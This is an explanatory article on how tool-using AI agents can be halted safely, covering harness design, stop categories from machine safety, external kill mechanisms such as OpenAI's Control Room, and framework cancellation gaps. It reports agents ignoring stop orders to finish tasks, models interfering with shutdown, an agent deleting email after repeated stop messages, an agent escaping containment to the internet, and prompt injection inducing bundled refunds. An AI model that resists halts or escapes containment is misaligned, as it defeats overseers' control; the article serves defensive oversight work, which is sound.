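# Safe states for language-model agents after an emergency halt: read-only tools and cleared working memory

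## How a tool-using agent works and what a safe state is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and read what they return. A tool is any function the program offers, such as a database query, a shell command, a web search or a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork, often with nobody watching each step. Sometimes a person or an automatic monitor has to stop an agent mid-task, for example because it is deleting the wrong files or following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. A halt is a stop that comes from outside the agent's plan. The safe state is the condition the halt should leave the system in so that harm does not continue or grow.

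Choosing a safe state takes some knowledge of the agent's loop, because the program around the model mostly determines what a halted agent can still do and what earlier information it will have when it runs again.

### The loop

Engineers call that program, which is ordinary software, the harness. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), it assembles each request to the model, runs the tools, determines which actions need a person's approval first, records the conversation, handles errors and shows the user what the agent has done.

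Suppose a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. The harness first sends the model a request containing general instructions, a list of the available tools and their inputs, some facts about the computer the harness is running on, and the task, which is to pay invoice 1042 if it matches the order. The model returns text, which may be a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a named tool with certain inputs. In this case, the model first makes a tool call to get the invoice. The harness queries the accounts database, appends the call and its result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then makes a call to get the order, and another to make the payment. The harness submits the payment to the bank, appends the bank's confirmation, and sends the whole conversation again. The loop ends when the model replies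 with a message and no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this sequence for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the user regains control.

The model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own"; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the tools. Joshi treats the model as untrusted for the same reason and calls its reply "a request, not a decision". A halt therefore does not depend on the model's cooperation, because the harness can block the next call whatever the model writes.

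But the harness has this power only over the tools it runs itself. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on the files and network a command can reach. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to agents. Those servers have to enforce their own limits.

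### Memory as text that the harness sends again

A language model retains no information from one request to the next. Apart from its training, it can draw only on the context window, the text it receives with each request, so the harness provides memory by resending the conversation every time. Bolin shows that each Codex request begins with an exact copy of the previous one and adds the new items at the end, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's service lets a harness refer to an earlier response instead of repeating it, but Codex does not use this option, mainly to keep every request self-contained and to suit customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data.

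Anthropic documents the same arrangement as the default for its own models, and adds that a developer can write the earlier replies in a conversation. The agent therefore works from a record of the past that the harness stores and can shorten, edit or replace. If the harness leaves a tool result out of the next request, the model has no way to tell that the lookup happened. The model also has no separate memory against which to check a false line that stays in the record. Working memory is the usual name for the conversation, tool results and notes that the harness puts into the context window during a task.

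Some exceptions matter when clearing an agent's memory after a halt. Anthropic offers, in beta, "message threads" in which its own servers keep the conversation and the harness sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Until then, clearing the harness's copy does not clear Anthropic's. Codex also sends some of the model's earlier reasoning back to OpenAI in encrypted form. The harness can discard this reasoning, but nobody on the user's side can read it to check for mistakes. Prompt caching does not bring back a passage that the harness has removed, because providers reuse computation from earlier requests only where a new request begins with exactly the same text.

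### What else a halt has to reach

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted file. Looking up an invoice normally has none. Some of the harnesses Joshi studied already use this distinction to save time. They start read-only calls before the model has finished its reply and hold back any call that writes.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a tool presents to another system to show that it is allowed to act there. The model usually doesn't need to see them. A credential remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the agent has been stopped.

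An agent can start a helper agent, a second loop with its own working memory, and give it part of the task. Stopping the first loop does not automatically stop the second.

Persistent memory consists of notes, files or databases that remain after a session ends and that the harness loads into later ones. Codex, for example, gathers a user's standing instructions from several places and puts them near the start of each new conversation. If an agent can write to persistent memory, text it wrote before a halt can reappear in a run long afterward.

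When a long task outgrows the context window, the harness replaces older conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Summaries paraphrase, as Joshi notes, and an instruction or decision lost in the paraphrase is hard to recover. An error can also remain in the summary after the tool result it came from is gone.

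### Safe states in machines and cars

The idea of a safe state is much older than language models. Lawmakers took the phrase into the EU AI Act, whose rules on human oversight call for a way to bring high-risk systems to a halt in one, but its meaning comes from machine safety. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines (EN 60204-1 in its European edition), has three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* sets out in plain terms:

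- **Category 0:** cut power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine, at once.
- **Category 1:** keep the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cut it.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

Category 1 exists because braking a heavy machine with a powered drive can stop it sooner than cutting the power. A spinning drum, for example, coasts without power. A manual from the motor maker JVL, which quotes the standard, limits emergency stops to category 0 or 1 and bases the choice on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is for changing operating modes, not for responding to danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*.

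The European Commission explains that restriction in its guide to the EU Machinery Directive. A control fault can restart a machine that has stopped with its power on, so the directive allows such a stop only if the control system monitors it. Even after an emergency stop, according to the guide, some components may need power to keep raised parts from falling, and cooling systems or dust extractors may have to keep running. An emergency stop must act as fast as possible "without creating additional risks", and it must also stop related equipment whose continued operation would be dangerous. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not trigger one.

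Much of this applies to the invoice agent. Killing its process and revoking its credentials at once resembles category 0. Letting a payment in progress finish before revoking access resembles category 1. An agent that pauses with all its permissions intact is in something like category 2, and the machine builders' objection applies to it, because one fault or stray message could start it paying invoices again. A read-only fallback, in which the agent can look things up but change nothing, is closer to the cooling system that keeps running. The comparison holds only if the remaining tools cannot do harm and something checks that the read-only restriction is still in place.

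Cars need a different kind of safe state because a car that loses power at speed is not safe. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has failed, the car may stop in its lane, leave the traffic lane first, or drive back to its depot. Reaching that condition can require working equipment. In one of SAE's examples, a car that loses its main electrical supply uses backup power to get there. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains nearly the same definition. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.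 Under the proposed guidance on end states summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot.

A writer for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argued that this flexibility can make the term meaningless, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system manages to reach, every system always reaches it. He proposed separating the state a car can attain from the state one should expect of it, given the road and the rest of the vehicle but ignoring defects in the automation itself. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best that any driver or computer could do. But suppose a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, and the car stops in the lane because it can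 no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping reduces the risk somewhat but falls short of what one should expect, and the automation has failed.

Agents need the same distinction. If the bank offers no way to cancel a payment once it has the order, a halt that lets the payment complete is like the case of the broken driveshaft. If the harness could have recorded that it was about to send the payment but didn't, and nobody knows whether money moved, the halt is like the case of the deer. The vendor should not call that result a safe state just because the process has stopped.

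### Refusing by default

The third idea comes from computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access unless specific conditions for granting it are met. They argued that a faulty rule meant to grant permission tends to refuse it, which someone soon reports, while a faulty rule meant to block access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Engineers now say that a system fails closed if it refuses access when its permission check is broken or unreachable, and fails open if it allows access. For an agent, this favours a short list of tools that stay available after a halt over a list of tools to block, because a forgotten tool will then be off.

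Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extended it to recovery and shutdown. They also warned that if a system saves the results of earlier checks to gain speed, it must update them when someone's authority changes, or the old permission stays in effect.

Fail-safe defaults do not settle what to do about an action that has already begun. Saltzer and Schroeder described this difficulty for an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption. They left this as a problem of what they called the dynamics of use. The problem is worse for an agent that has moved money out of one account but not yet into the other, because refusing its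 next call causes the damage.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A press without power is at rest, except for the raised parts that concern the Commission, and its operator can see where it stopped. The invoice agent, by contrast, acts on computers that belong to other people. Once its payment order has reached the bank, the bank's server will process it even if the harness is no longer running. If the harness stops before the reply arrives, the order may have been lost on the way, be waiting in a queue, or have gone through. These cases look identical from the harness's side.

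Even on a single machine, a harness can report that a command has stopped while it is still running. Joshi tested his own harness with a command that had a three-second time limit. In one mode, the harness reported that the command had timed out, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and kept the turn open for 45 seconds. A model that receives a false timeout report may well try the command again, and retrying a payment could mean paying twice.

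An agent also restarts differently from a press, because it starts from text rather than from the physical position of its parts. That text may describe an invoice as unpaid after a clerk has paid it by hand during the halt, or still contain the planted instruction that led to the halt. Machine standards guard against unintended restarts, but there is little reason for them to cover intentional restarts from an incorrect record of what the machine was doing.

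An agent's safe state therefore has to cover more than the agent's own stillness. It comes to three conditions:

1. **No new side effects.** Once the halt has taken hold, neither the agent nor its helpers nor any process they left running begins another change in the outside world.
2. **Known outcomes for those already begun.** For every side effect that was under way, the people in charge can find out whether it happened, did not happen or happened in part.
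3. **No harmful carry-over.** Nothing that the harness loads into the next run, from working or persistent memory, leads the agent to repeat the harm or to act on facts that are no longer true.

These conditions can conflict. Revoking every credential at once is a strong way to meet the first condition, but the harness may need a working credential to check with the bank whether the payment went through. Wiping the working memory helps with the third but may destroy the only record of which calls had started.

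## How the stop order reaches the agent

A person can stop an agent by sending the model a message or by halting the software around the model. The message works only if the model reads it in time and obeys, whereas halting the software works whatever the model does, as long as the halt covers everything the agent is using. In an emergency, most people will probably try the message first because the chat box where they assigned the task is already open.

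### Messages to the model

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, tried to stop an agent by message in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps, to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. She explained on X that her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation, and the summary dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting email and continued after she sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop. She ran to the computer and killed the process by hand.

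A stop message can fail in two ways, which look the same to the person who sent it. The harness may hold the message until the agent finishes its current turn, so the order reaches the model too late. Or the harness may include the message in its next request to the model, and the model may continue working anyway.

OpenClaw has a stop that bypasses the model. Its documentation lists messages, including "stop", that the program itself recognises as orders to abort the run, but only if the message contains nothing else. Yue's messages were longer, which may be why the program passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. If so, the agent's owner, an expert in the field, missed a working stop control under pressure. A physical emergency stop avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on wording.

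Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often models disobey a standard notice that a server can use to ask an agent to withdraw. The idea comes from robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated crawlers to stay away from some of its pages. One version of the notice, for agents that are already working, states that the operation has been halted and tells any agent reading it to issue no further commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator.

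In the main halt experiment, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and then write a summary. The models chose their own commands, none of which could change anything. The harness delivered the halt after the first or second command. In 20 runs it added the notice to the end of the command's output, where a server could realistically put it. In another 20 runs it inserted the same text into the conversation as a message.

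No agent stopped in any of the 40 runs. After the notice, agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly all that remained of the job. None of the 20 final reports mentioned the notice when it appeared in command output, while all 20 did when it came as a message, though typically after the agent had finished its planned work. A reply such as "I have received your request to stop" is therefore not evidence that the agent has stopped.

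According to Munirathinam, the models in the first group were reading the output for disk and memory figures and treated the rest as noise. There is also good reason for a model not to take orders from tool output, because attackers plant instructions there. But neither explanation covers the runs in which the halt arrived as a message and the model plainly understood it. Munirathinam attributes those to the models' drive to complete the task. In other experiments, some models have even interfered with a shutdown to finish their work.

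The result does not hold for every model. Munirathinam repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, putting the notice in the output of the second command, and the model stopped in 16 of 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini finished the whole health check in all ten runs without a halt notice, so the notice made it stop in the other runs. It mentioned the halt in 19 of the 20 runs with the notice, so in at least three of them it mentioned the order but continued.

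A separate experiment tested whether agents would stay away from a server that displayed a notice prohibiting automated access when they first connected. Obedience at that point turned out to be a poor guide to obedience later on:

| Model | Withdrew when told not to start | Stopped when a halt appeared in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10, then 0 of 20 in the repeat |
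| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4o-mini always obeyed before it started a job but never once it was working. Gemini obeyed more often than GPT-4o-mini at that stage. An operator who tests only whether an agent will refuse a forbidden job therefore learns little about whether it will stop a job it has already started.

Other text in the context window can also outweigh a notice. In a small pilot, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs when it had only the task and the prohibition. When its instructions added that the server's owner had authorised the check, it went ahead in four of five. Munirathinam considers this arguably correct, since the owner is entitled to make an exception. But a halted agent nearly always still has the task in its context, and the task itself looks like permission to continue.

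Milder orders did not work. A notice asking agents to slow down had no measurable effect on how many commands they ran, and Munirathinam suggests that a model can't really track how fast it sends requests. When a notice only advised caution, no agent passed the warning on to its operator in 100 runs across five models.

These percentages may not hold for current models, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. With 20 runs, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The task was also harmless, and the only reason given for the halt was the operator's request. A model might respond differently to a notice that it was deleting the wrong files. The variation does carry over to newer models, so operators have to measure whether a model obeys a stop message, and measure again after each change of model.

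### Instructions given in advance

A model may be more willing to stop if it knows from the start when it should. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, studied agents that could choose to quit a task. Unlike a halt, quitting doesn't involve an order from outside the agent, but it does show how readily a model will leave work unfinished.

The study tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in which the user's request was innocent but left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to withdraw an entire Bitcoin balance to a wallet address saved in a note. A language model simulated the tools, inventing their results and setting up situations in which the agent was likely to go wrong. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness.

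Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second told the model it could quit at any time, which raised the average safety score by 0.17. The third told the model it *must* quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that permission to quit does not overcome, and that explicit orders work much better.

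The results varied widely between models. Under the strictest instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58%, and its safety score rose from 0.89 to 1.87, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. GPT-5, the safest model to begin with, improved from 1.78 to 2.11 while quitting only 12% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, never quit and became very slightly less safe.

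An agent can abandon most of its tasks and remain almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to agents mostly quitting tasks they would have got wrong anyway. Most models scored only around 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before they had the option to quit, so they had little to lose. The same instructions could reduce helpfulness much more on routine work, where the agent would usually have succeeded.

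Both studies tested GPT-4o. It quit more than half of its tasks when it had a rule about quitting from the start, and it never stopped when Munirathinam gave it an unexpected halt order. The tasks were too different for a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that developers should put a rule about stop orders into an agent's standing instructions and not rely on the order alone. Neither study tested such a rule. The rule would also have to stay in the context window while the agent runs, which Yue's instruction did not.

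### Blocks outside the model

The harness runs the loop, so it can end it without any action by the model. Munirathinam built a simple version, an interceptor that scans every tool result for the marker that begins the halt notice and ends the loop as soon as it finds one, before the model gets another turn.

Munirathinam tested the interceptor on a mock task with six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model did 20 runs with the interceptor, 20 in which it only received the stop notice, and 10 with no halt. The interceptor stopped all 120 of its runs and never triggered in the 60 runs without a halt. With only the notice, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. The agents that received only the notice made a total of 195 tool calls after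 it arrived.

Munirathinam explains that the perfect score follows almost by definition, because the interceptor ends the loop whenever it sees the marker. The experiment checked that the code worked with the way six real models call tools, including when they make several calls at once. The 28 of 120 figure is more informative, because it shows how much an operator gives up by relying on the models and because the five that mostly carried on included Claude Sonnet 5, which is much newer than GPT-4o.

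This interceptor has two weaknesses that a production system should avoid. It acts only when a tool result comes back, so a ten-minute command can delay the halt by ten minutes. It also reacts to the marker no matter who wrote it, so anyone who can put the marker on a web page that the agent reads can stop the agent. This is a nuisance, although less dangerous than being able to start the agent. A harness can avoid both problems by accepting stop orders only through a separate channel restricted to operators and monitors, and by checking that channel while tools are running as well as between calls.

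A block can also go in other places, and its position determines which parts of the agent keep running. Yue killed the process. If the company with the invoice agent killed its harness process, no new payments would begin, but the program waiting to record the bank's answer would stop too. If the harness keeps running but refuses further tool calls, it can still record what happened to the payment it has already sent. A block can also go in the servers that run the model, so that the harness keeps running but gets no more replies. This block works even if the harness is faulty or the agent has tampered with it.

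Munirathinam notes that the interceptor has no effect on anything running outside the loop it wraps. A helper agent with its own loop therefore needs its own interceptor, or both loops need to check the same stop signal.

### Detecting, deciding and delivering

Even a perfect block has no effect until someone or something activates it. The time from the first harmful act to the stop is the total time it takes to detect the problem, decide to intervene, and deliver the order. Yue was watching her inbox and wanted the agent to stop at once, so nearly all of her delay was in delivery. An agent that works overnight with nobody watching may do most of its damage before anyone notices.

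Most of the delay in stopping an agent can come after staff have acknowledged the alert, as it did in a failure at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run had reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to do. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, a monitoring alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first contacted an outside service, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives much the same sequence.

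Roughly 162 minutes passed between first contact and the end of the run. Detection took 12 minutes and acknowledgement took three. The remaining 147 minutes, about nine tenths of the total, passed after a person had seen the alert.

Neither account breaks that time down into deciding and delivery. The automatic stop was meant to make the decision itself, so a person had to decide only after it failed, and would first have had to notice the failure. When someone has acknowledged an alert and the stop is supposed to be automatic, everyone has a reason to believe that the problem is over. A stop system therefore needs to check that the run has ended and raise a second, louder alert if it has not.

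The stop mechanism also needs regular testing, because people can't tell a broken one from a working one until somebody uses it. Stan reports that two days before the incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

Stopping the agent automatically on every alert saves time, but false alarms will also stop it, and a stop in the middle of a task can itself do damage. If a person has to confirm each stop, the harm continues until that person, who may be asleep, responds to the alert. A sensible compromise is to let the monitor stop the agent when the suspected harm is serious or irreversible and ask a person about other alerts.

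After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. TechSpot reported that work would resume once the company had validated its fixes and done further adversarial testing. It also said that the model involved would not resume training.

### Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central service that tracks the jobs in which the company's researchers run models, such as training, evaluation and data processing, and stops those jobs when a safety or security concern arises. The service works with OpenAI's monitoring systems and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

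Large models run in many data centres, which engineers design so that no single failure will bring the service down, as Stan notes in summarising reporting by Bloomberg. Experts say this redundancy makes a kill switch harder to implement. A central service addresses the difficulty by requiring each copy of the model to get permission before it does any work, so the operator doesn't have to find and shut down the copies one by one.

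凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's account, describes how OpenAI stops a training job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. When they find a possible problem, they either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on how serious the risk is. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to OpenAI's Control Room. The next time the job requests inference (asks a model to process text and produce a reply), the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

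This check suits agents well because an agent can't choose another action without a reply from the model. Refusing inference therefore stops an agent even if its harness has a bug or the model would have ignored a stop message.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the permission check, which stores recent results so that the system doesn't have to repeat the same check for every request. This matters when a great many requests are arriving, but it means a saved approval can remain in use for a while after the permission has been withdrawn. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this risk in saved permissions. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is working to reduce the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

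The 35-second limit covers only delivery, which begins after detection and any human decision. If a stop of this kind had worked in September and staff had ordered it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended a little under 16 minutes after first contact instead of 162. If the monitor had ordered the stop itself, the run would have ended in under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection. Once delivery takes seconds, most of the remaining gain comes from faster detection.

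A 35-second delay is probably fine for a training run in a closed environment, but an invoice agent that completes a payment every five seconds could make seven more in that time. The company running it would want a shorter cache, or a second block in the harness that takes effect before the next payment.

Control Room stops model output but not tools that are already running. If the model has started a script that deletes old files from a thousand folders, the script will keep deleting them after the inference engine starts refusing the agent's requests, because it doesn't need any further replies from the model. An operator who sees in Control Room that a job has stopped knows that the agent will not choose any new actions, but has to find out separately what its earlier actions are still doing.

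According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have a different, more centralised design, with their own procedures for taking a model offline. Customers therefore can't use Control Room to stop an agent built on OpenAI's models, and have to build a stop control into the harness.

### When the stop system fails

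OpenAI built Control Room's permission check to fail closed when it gets no answer, so model output stops if Control Room goes down. 凤凰网 adds that output also stops if someone switches Control Room off or tampers with it, and that the refusals last until the service is back.

Failing closed matters more for a stop system than for most other software, because whatever caused the emergency may also make the stop system fail. An attacker who has taken over an agent has a motive to disable the stop system, and an agent may also disable it in order to finish its task. If the system fails closed, disabling it stops the agent instead of letting it continue.

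The drawback is that ordinary faults also stop agents. OpenAI gives an example of the general problem in its write-up of an outage unrelated to Control Room. A configuration change overloaded some shared infrastructure, and a service that helps limit how many requests each customer can make became unhealthy. Codex then refused legitimate requests with an error telling users that they had sent too many.

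Some designers choose to fail open for this reason. Munirathinam wrote a version of the withdrawal notice for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. It can either warn an agent that tries to change something or block the change. If the component that makes this check stops responding, Kubernetes lets the change through, because otherwise one broken component could block all changes, including those needed to repair it. That is reasonable for a notice that Munirathinam explicitly does not offer as a security control, but it would be a poor choice if the check were the only safeguard against a malfunctioning agent with access to a company's bank account.

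A system that fails closed must still let people in to repair it. Munirathinam's Kubernetes check exempts certain administrators and the cluster's own internal accounts. A stop system can similarly refuse only agents' requests and give human staff separate access. The exemption has to be narrow, because an agent that runs under an administrator's account, as many do for convenience, would inherit it.

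A fail-closed system also turns its own outages into halts that nobody ordered. If the permission service goes down for ten minutes, every agent that depends on it stops once its cached permission expires. For research jobs, the loss is mostly computing time. For a company with 200 agents handling payments and customer records, the outage could interrupt 200 tasks at arbitrary points. A stop system that refuses permission more readily will halt agents more often, so their tools and records have to handle more sudden stops, and operators have less reason to treat such stops as rare.

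## Tool calls under way and work left half done

Stops in the middle of a task are fairly common. In one person's harness logs, Joshi counted 320 completed turns and 40 that the person stopped. Even a stop order that reaches the harness at once can come too late for a tool call that has already started. A payment order from the invoice agent's harness crosses the network and waits in the bank's queue before any money moves, and then the bank's reply has to travel back. How much a stop can change depends on how far the call has got.

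### The life of one call

A stop can completely prevent a tool call that the harness has not yet started. Under Joshi's rule, a harness that has accepted a stop starts no more tools and sends the model no more requests. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can break this rule, because one model reply may contain several calls and the stop may arrive between the first and the second. Checking before each call prevents this. The harness also has to withdraw any pending approval request, or a clerk who clicks "allow" a minute later could start a payment after the halt.

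Once the harness has sent the order, the company can only ask the bank to cancel it, if the bank allows that. A local program cannot guarantee that it can cancel a request a remote service has accepted if the service offers no way to cancel it (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*).

The call commits when the bank moves the money. Stopping the agent after that doesn't affect the payment, but it can keep the confirmation from being recorded. If the harness shuts down before the bank's reply arrives, the company has paid invoice 1042 but has no record of the payment.

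Even after the reply arrives, the harness may stop before saving the confirmation. If the run later resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, it may repeat the payment. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate type of fault, alongside faults before the change, during it, after it but before the reply, and during the clean-up.

Joshi's logging rule limits the damage in all these cases. The harness logs each call that has side effects before the tool starts, and logs each result before showing it to anyone. After a sudden stop, somebody has to check only the logged calls that have no result. In Joshi's harness the log survives a killed process but not necessarily a power cut, because the harness hands each entry to the operating system without waiting for it to reach the disk.

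### Commands that outlive the stop

Joshi's harness, which had reported a timeout for a command that was still running, also gave a false report after an interruption. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect. The harness waited for it to finish and exited after about 30 seconds with the code that normally signals success. This happened in all three trials. The harness did follow the other half of the stop rule by sending the model no new request.

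When Joshi killed the harness outright, the command stopped too, again in three of three trials. This was Joshi's own harness, running in a mode that exits after one task, so the result may not apply to others. Joshi has seen commands keep running after a crash in other harnesses. Even with this one, in 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the harness exited.

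The usual way to stop a local command is to kill its process group, which contains the command and normally every process it has started. This would have ended Joshi's 30-second command, but it does not cancel a request that the command has already sent to another computer.

### What six frameworks do when they stop

Most developers build their harnesses from a framework, a library that supplies the loop and functions for pausing, cancelling and limiting the time of a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these functions in six frameworks against four expectations that an operator would naturally have:

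1. While a run waits for approval, no action that the approval step should hold back takes effect.
2. An action that a person has rejected never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan infers the expectations from function names, documentation and a bug report that one framework's maintainers filed, and leaves open whether each gap is a bug or a design choice, though the difference hardly matters to an operator who has just clicked "reject".

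Khan wrote the smallest possible workflow for each test case, with ordinary functions as the tools and no language model. Each tool wrote to a log at the moment its action would take effect. Khan also decided in advance what would count as a failure. The table shows when actions took effect even though the operator would have expected them not to.

| Framework | During an approval pause | A second time on resuming | After cancellation | After a timeout |
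|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, in worker threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in worker threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes, in worker threads | Caller waits past the deadline and the action takes effect |
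| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failures during an approval pause are the most serious, because they defeat the purpose of asking for approval. Suppose the invoice agent makes two calls in one step, one to change a supplier's bank details, which needs a clerk's approval, and one to pay that supplier. The framework pauses the first call but lets the second finish. By the time the clerk sees that the new details look suspicious, the agent has already sent the payment.

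To check that this was not limited to the hand-written tests, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. Responding quickly doesn't prevent this, because the framework finishes the step before anyone can answer the request.

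Work repeated after resuming has a different cause. LangGraph and its JavaScript version restart the interrupted step from the beginning, so they repeat anything the step did before the pause. LangGraph's documentation warns developers about this. Three of the other frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

### How often models trigger the problem

The approval failure occurs only when a model makes several tool calls in one reply. Khan ran four models 300 times each on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce such replies, and passed the results through LangGraph. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. It took effect every time a model bundled its calls. Khan acknowledges that the earlier tests gave reason to expect this, since LangGraph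 runs everything in the step anyway. The new runs show how often each model bundles its calls on tasks selected to encourage it.

Khan calls the gap latent because it mostly stays hidden in more ordinary work. He recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools on τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things in parallel but mostly made changes one at a time. The other experiment had measured replies that combined a consequential call with a harmless lookup, but none of the 71 replies with a consequential call on τ-bench did this. GPT-4o made two or more changes in nine of its 52 such replies, and Claude never did.

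This protection depends only on how the models tend to behave, and it disappears when the task changes. When given jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause a model to request actions together. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o bundled the refund with other calls in 95 of 100 runs, though Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

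Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures in the frameworks' issue trackers, including work that ran again on resuming and a task that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None describes an action that went through while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Either such actions are rare in practice, or the people affected don't notice them.

### Why a program cannot always interrupt a tool

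Whether a cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Python programs often run many tasks in one thread, switching between them when one has to wait, for example for a network reply. Python cancels such a task by raising an error inside it at one of these waiting points, which normally ends the task. A tool that blocks the thread while it waits would freeze all the other tasks, so frameworks run it in a separate worker thread. Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside, because the thread may hold a lock or be halfway through changing shared data. The framework can only stop waiting for the thread, so the person who cancelled sees the run end while the thread continues and, for example, makes a payment.

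JavaScript has a similar difficulty even without worker threads. A promise, an object that stands for a result that has not arrived yet, has no built-in way to stop the work behind it. A program can send an abort signal, but the running code has to check for it and act on it. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the abort, but the action still took effect afterwards. The same logic, written as an ordinary task in Python, stopped cleanly.

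Stopping cleanly helps only if the tool has not yet sent its request. If the Python task has sent the payment order and is waiting for the reply, cancelling the task ends the wait but leaves the order with the bank.

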